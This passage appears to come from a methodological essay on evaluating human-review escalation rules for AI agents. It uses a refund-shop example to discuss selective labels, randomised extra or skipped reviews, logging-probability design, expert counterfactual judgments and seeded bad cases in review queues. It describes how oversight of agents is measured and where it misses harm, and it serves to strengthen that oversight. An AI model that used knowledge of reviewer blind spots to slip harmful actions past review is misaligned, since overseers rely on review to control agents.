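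*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) treats load as part of the state. Load rises by one whenever a case goes to the human and stays the same when the AI handles it. The simulated reviewer improves during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve, and starts each session fresh. The curves come from assumptions based on psychological research, so the shop would need to replace them with its own curves.

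Load is then another changing input, like the payment score in the complaint example, but it carries over from one episode to the next. An analyst using the g-formula would have to simulate a reviewer's whole shift instead of one episode at a time.

### Approved, unreviewed and blocked actions

All these estimates also need a record of harm that doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion. In the coding study, Dissanayake and colleagues had usable results for 71 tasks with a hidden defect, and participants resolved the defect in 28. A log that counted accepted work as correct would have recorded no failures. Asking reviewers how sure they were would not have helped much, because participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't resolve the defect.

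Harm from unreviewed actions may go unnoticed. Suppose the shop later checks every reviewed refund against the carrier's records, but learns of only 40% of harmful unreviewed refunds. Without any review, 285 refunds in 10,000 would be harmful and the shop would record 114 of them. Under the medium-and-high rule at the original review quality, 85 would be harmful and the shop would record 64. Review prevents 200 harmful refunds but appears to prevent only 50. If the shop learned of only 25% of harmful unreviewed refunds, reviewing medium-risk refunds would seem to achieve nothing. The shop can correct the estimate by dividing the recorded rate by the detection rate, but it needs to know the detection rate for each risk class.

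When a reviewer blocks an action, its consequences never happen, so they can't be recorded. If a reviewer refuses a refund, for example, the shop avoids any wrong payment but may never learn whether the customer was owed the money. If the shop counted every refusal as harm prevented, a reviewer who refused everything would look perfect.

### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies this kind of missing outcome in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them. The decisions being evaluated therefore determine which outcomes ("labels") the analyst sees, and the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample.

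Suppose the shop wants to replace its reviewers with an automatic check and tests the check on 1,000 refund requests the reviewers have already decided. They refused 100 and approved 900, of which 27 turned out to be wrong.

| | Check approves | Check refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved | 850 (17 wrong) | 50 (10 wrong) |
| Reviewer refused | 30 (unknown) | 70 (unknown) |

Among approvals with known outcomes, 2% of the check's are wrong, compared with 3% of the reviewers'. But the check would also pay 30 refunds that the reviewers refused, and nobody knows how many of those would be wrong. The check would therefore make between 17 and 47 wrong payments, while the reviewers made 27. If more than ten of the 30 are wrong, the check would make more wrong payments than the reviewers did.

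The uncertainty comes entirely from cases that the reviewers refused and the check would approve. Similarly, a log from a strict stopping gate can't be used to test a looser one. D'Amour found the same asymmetry when evaluating a model for small loans. If the model would have approved a loan that the loan officers refused, there was no repayment to observe.

A log can hide this problem by storing missing outcomes as zeros. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded label as Y = Z × Y*, where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if the decision revealed it and 0 otherwise. A zero can mean either "no harm" or "never observed". If the shop's database did this, it would count all 30 unknown refunds as correct payments.

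Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the problem by using differences between decision-makers, a method they call contraction. Suppose the shop assigns refunds to two reviewers at random, 1,000 each. The lenient one approves 950 and the strict one approves 850, 15 of them wrongly. The analyst takes the lenient reviewer's 950 approvals, whose outcomes are all known, and has the check refuse the 100 with the highest risk scores. If 12 of the remaining 850 are wrong, the check has done better than the strict reviewer at the same approval rate. This works even if the reviewers relied on information that isn't in the log. But it assumes that the check would also have refused the 50 refunds that the lenient reviewer refused, so it may make the check look better than it is.

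*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that contraction depends on disagreement between reviewers. If every reviewer refuses refunds to new bank accounts, the log contains no outcome for any of those refunds, and the shop can't tell whether the reviewers are right or are all making the same mistake.

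## Designing logs so that future rules can be tested

Most of the gaps in the shop's evidence come from decisions that its rule never or hardly ever made. The shop can fill them by changing how it collects its next log. For an action with risk score s, adding random draws on both sides of the threshold θ gives

P(review | s) = ε if s ≤ θ, and 1 − δ if s > θ.

Here ε is the chance of a random extra review, and δ is the chance of skipping a review that would normally happen. If ε is above zero, the log includes reviews of low-scoring actions, so an analyst can test lower thresholds. Testing higher thresholds requires δ above zero.

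When the software decides at random whether to send a case for review, it should record the probability it used, because an analyst who reconstructs it later may get it wrong. It should also record the result of the draw separately from whether the case was actually reviewed. If staff override some of the draws, the analyst can then see which reviews were random.

### The price of extra reviews

Under its original rule, the shop reviewed a random 2% of low-risk refunds. Raising this to 10% makes it much easier to estimate what would happen if the shop reviewed every refund.

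| | 2% of low-risk refunds | 10% of low-risk refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk reviews | 140 | 700 |
| All reviews | 1,090 | 1,650 |
| Largest weight | 50 | 10 |
| Effective sample size | 275 | 1,200 |
| Standard error (points) | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Chance that no reviewed low-risk refund is harmful | 76% | 25% |

The 560 extra reviews cost €1,120 at €2 each. They prevent fewer than two harmful refunds, so the shop is paying almost entirely for information.

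The extra reviews also raise the load from about 11 to 16.5 reviews per shift, which could make the reviewers less careful and so change what the shop is trying to measure. The shop could hire more reviewers, or keep the 2% rate and wait for 50,000 refunds. Waiting would also produce 700 low-risk reviews, but the agent may change in the meantime.

The probability doesn't have to be the same for all low-risk refunds. Only one of the 50 refunds to new bank accounts went to review. Reviewing half of them would take about 24 more reviews and provide the first real evidence about that group.

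### Omitted reviews

Adding reviews at random takes reviewers' time, while skipping them at random exposes someone to harm. Skipping the review of a high-risk refund saves €2 but raises the chance of harm from 5% to 30%, which costs the shop €10 on average. If a skipped review lets an agent delete a customer's files, the loss falls on someone who never agreed to the experiment, and it may be permanent. Adding reviews is cheaper and safer, but it only helps to test stricter rules. An organisation that wants to test a rule with fewer reviews needs to skip some at random.

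Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe handles the same problem with fraud. In his example, a model scores payments from 0 to 100 and the system blocks those above 50. Nobody learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, so the system lets through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise block. In his invented figures, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50. The system lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Because the sample is 1 in 20, about 80,000 of the high-scoring payments are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50, so the threshold catches 89% of all fraud.

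Manapat recommends lowering the probability of letting a payment through as its score rises. The system might let many payments through at a score of 51 but only one in 1,000 or 10,000 at 100. The company can then set a monthly budget for the fraud it knowingly accepts and spend most of it where the model is least certain. The drawback is that a single payment let through with a probability of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000. That weight doesn't affect the estimated difference between thresholds of 50 and 62, because both block every payment above 62.

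An organisation can also restrict randomisation to a band around the threshold, which statisticians call a tie-breaker design. Cases above the band always get the treatment, cases below it never do, and cases inside it are assigned at random. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018) uses the width of the band to set the amount of randomisation, with a width of zero giving an ordinary regression discontinuity. A wider band provides more information but gives up more of the treatment's immediate benefit, a trade-off that *Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) calls fundamental. Cases inside the band usually have a one-half probability of treatment. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) finds strong advantages in other designs when the organisation can't treat half of the cases, which is the normal situation for an escalation rule.

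In the earlier example with a fixed threshold of 0.7, the shop could skip review for a random 10% of the 1,500 refunds that scored between 0.7 and 0.9, leaving 150 unreviewed. If the true harm rate without review is 8%, about 12 of these would be harmful, seven or eight more than with review. The 95% interval for the rate would be roughly 4% to 13%. That is a little wider than the earlier bounds of 6% to 11%, but it requires no assumption about how harm changes with the score. Skipping half of the reviews would narrow the interval to about 6% to 10%, but would allow about 37 more harmful refunds than reviewing them all.

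The shop could instead skip reviews only for actions it can undo, such as issuing a voucher it can later cancel. Very few of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, so this restriction may exclude few actions. But those few include the actions for which a missed review does the most damage, and results for vouchers don't show what would happen with bank transfers.

For irreversible actions, the safest place to test a looser rule is a sandbox with saved states or simulated customers. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and a limited set of actions, then adding complexity as trust in the controls grows. A sandbox can show how an agent behaves without review, but the harm rate measured there is only as realistic as the tasks and simulated customers.

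### Choosing the probabilities

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) works out which logging probabilities make inverse probability weighting most accurate, as measured by mean squared error (the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value). Each case has one decision and an outcome of 0 or 1. In the main example, a streaming service chooses what to recommend, and the outcome is 1 if the user plays the recommended item.

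The best probabilities depend on what the organisation knows before it collects the log. In the table, π(a) is the probability that the target rule makes decision a in a given kind of case, and μ(a) is the probability that the outcome is 1 after that decision.

| Known in advance | Best logging probabilities |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Equal for all options |
| The target rule | The same as the target rule's |
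| The target rule and μ | Proportional to π(a) × √μ(a) |
| Several possible target rules and μ | Proportional to √(average of π(a)²) × √μ(a) |

The first two rows protect against the worst case. The factor √μ(a) appears because an outcome of 0 adds nothing to the weighted sum, so most of the noise comes from outcomes of 1. If μ is only a rough estimate, Douglas and colleagues recommend moving the estimates for the options towards their average.

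A threshold rule always makes the same decision for the same score. If the shop wants to test only one such rule, the most accurate log comes from running that rule, which is the live trial the shop wanted to avoid.

If the shop gives equal importance to its four candidate rules (no review, high risk only, medium and high risk, and everything), the last formula gives review rates of 27% for low-risk refunds, 33% for medium-risk ones and 41% for high-risk ones. The largest standard error among the four estimates would fall from 0.41 to 0.21 percentage points. But the shop would need about 2,900 reviews instead of 1,090, and about 203 refunds would cause harm instead of 157, because most high-risk refunds would go unreviewed.

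The formula has this effect because it minimises only the estimation error. For a single known target rule, Douglas and colleagues prove that the log that minimises this error contains at least as many outcomes of 1 as the target rule would produce. That is welcome when 1 means a user played a song, but not when it means harm. An organisation should therefore set its safety limits first, such as reviewing at least 90% of high-risk refunds, and use the formula only within them.

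Another of their results helps in choosing ε. If n cases of a given kind are expected, making a decision with probability above 1/(μ × (n + 1)) is certain to give a lower estimation error than never making it. For reviews of low-risk refunds, this threshold is 1/(0.002 × 7,001), or about 7%. At the original 2%, an analyst who assumed that reviewed low-risk refunds never do harm would have a typical error of 0.19 percentage points for the rule that reviews everything, compared with 0.29 for the properly weighted estimate. At 10%, the weighted estimate's typical error falls to 0.17, which is lower than the error from assuming no harm.

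### Randomising every step

Episodes with many decisions need repeated randomisation. The model for this is the micro-randomised trial, which randomises each participant again at every decision point, for example between sending a suggestion and sending nothing. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015) proposed the design in *Micro-Randomized Trials* for health apps meant to offer help at the right moment. *Evaluation Methods Applied to Digital Health Interventions* describes a trial of an app called HeartSteps in which each participant could be randomised up to 210 times in 42 days. Each draw was independent of earlier draws and of the participant's responses.

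Researchers measure a proximal outcome soon after each decision. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* gives mood over the next hour and daily step count as examples. The primary analysis estimates the average effect of the intervention over time, and researchers use secondary analyses to look for circumstances in which it works better.

For an AI agent, each proposed action is a decision point, and the proximal outcome could be harm within the next few steps. The study that sent tool calls to review at random used the same kind of repeated draw but measured success at the end of the task. With 1,000 episodes of ten calls each and a review probability of 10%, the log contains about 1,000 reviewed calls and 9,000 unreviewed ones. That may be enough to estimate the short-term effect of a review. But harm that appears after those few steps won't count, and the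 estimate applies only if later calls continue to go to review 10% of the time.

The same log contains about 350 episodes with no reviews and almost certainly none with ten reviews. If the shop already knows which threshold it wants to test, it can instead apply the new threshold to 10% of whole episodes, chosen at random. Each of those episodes then has a weight of 10, regardless of its length. But such a log provides little evidence about other thresholds, and the test applies the new rule to some customers.

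### Asking experts about the other decision

An organisation can also ask experts what would have happened if the rule had made the other decision. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) calls these judgments counterfactual annotations.

Adding expert judgments to the log as extra cases can bias the estimate even if every judgment is correct. Suppose half of all cases turn out well, regardless of the decision. A log with one good case and one bad case gives the correct success rate of 1/2. An expert then correctly judges that the good case would also have turned out well under the other decision. If the analyst adds this judgment as a third case, the success rate becomes 2/3 because the good case counts twice. Tang and Wiens avoid this by giving each case a total weight of 1 and dividing it between the recorded outcome and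 the judgments.

They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment, using 50 datasets of 1,000 episodes. Software generated the judgments, so the results don't show how accurate clinicians would be. Outcomes ranged from −1 to 1, and the typical errors (root mean squared errors) were as follows.

| Data used | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Log alone | 0.113 |
| Perfect judgments added as extra cases | 0.128 |
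| Perfect judgments with divided weights | 0.013 |
| Judgments that assume the old rule continues | 0.070 |
| The same judgments after a correction | 0.028 |

The fourth row is the most realistic for long episodes. The method requires experts to predict what would happen if the target rule made all the later decisions, but they are more likely to imagine the rule they know. Tang and Wiens use the log to estimate the resulting bias and subtract it.

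A later paper, *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024), shows that biased judgments can make an estimate worse than having no judgments at all. It recommends using judgments only to fit the outcome model in a doubly robust estimator. The recorded outcomes then correct the bias on average if the escalation probabilities are known and positivity holds. In a test on hospital records of potassium treatment, using 100 judgments written by a language model, the recommended estimator had the smallest error of all the methods and Tang and Wiens's estimator had the largest. The guarantee did not strictly apply in this test because the researchers had to estimate the probabilities of the doctors' decisions.

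For the shop, suppose reviewers predict that 0.6% of low-risk refunds would do harm after review, when the true rate is 0.2%. An estimate based only on their predictions would overstate the number of harmful refunds under a review-everything policy by 28. The 140 reviewed low-risk refunds can correct this error on average, but the outcome model does little to reduce the noise when harm is this rare. A plain threshold rule would send no low-risk refunds to review, so the whole error would remain.

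### Known bad cases in the review queue

Random escalation shows what review achieves at the current workload. To measure how many bad actions reviewers catch, Reid and colleagues recommend adding synthetic failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses to the approval queue. For cases from past operation, someone with enough time and resources first has to establish the right answer. Comparing those answers with the decisions reviewers make under their normal workload shows which kinds of failure they miss.

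The shop needs to know whether reviewers would catch more than half of the harmful refunds at 30 reviews a shift. It could apply the medium-and-high rule in 100 randomly chosen shifts and add one known bad refund to each. If reviewers catch 60 of the 100, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 50% to 69%, which is barely enough to favour the broader rule. The software must stop these added refunds from taking effect even if a reviewer approves them.

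Seeded cases can make reviewers look better than they are. One extra bad refund per shift raises the share of bad cases in the queue from about 8% to 11%, which may make them easier to spot. If the shop takes seeded cases only from refunds that reviewers refused in the past, it leaves out the kinds of harm reviewers tend to miss.

### From the log to a live trial

An analyst should begin with the evidence that exposes nobody to new risk, and collect more only if it could change the decision.

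1. Before looking at any results, the organisation writes down the candidate rules, the most harm and review work it will accept, and how certain it needs to be.
2. The analyst checks that the log is complete, especially the outcomes of unreviewed actions and the time of any harm.
3. The analyst replays each candidate rule on the log. For finished work or a stricter stopping gate, this may be enough to evaluate the rule.
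4. For other rules, the analyst checks the overlap among the actions whose treatment would change. If it is good, weighting or a doubly robust method can estimate the result. If it is poor, the analyst calculates bounds and tests how far hidden causes could change them.
5. The organisation rejects any rule that fails its limits under every plausible assumption.
6. If several rules remain, the organisation collects the missing evidence through sandbox reruns, random extra reviews or seeded cases. Tang and Wiens advise asking for expert judgments only after a rule has passed every check on past data, because experts' time is expensive. Random omissions come last, and only where the possible harm is small or reversible.
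7. The organisation tries the best remaining rule on a small random share of episodes, with a limit on harm that ends the trial. Each group needs its own reviewers. Before the trial starts, the analyst records what the log predicts, and the organisation extends the rule to more episodes only if the results are close to that prediction.
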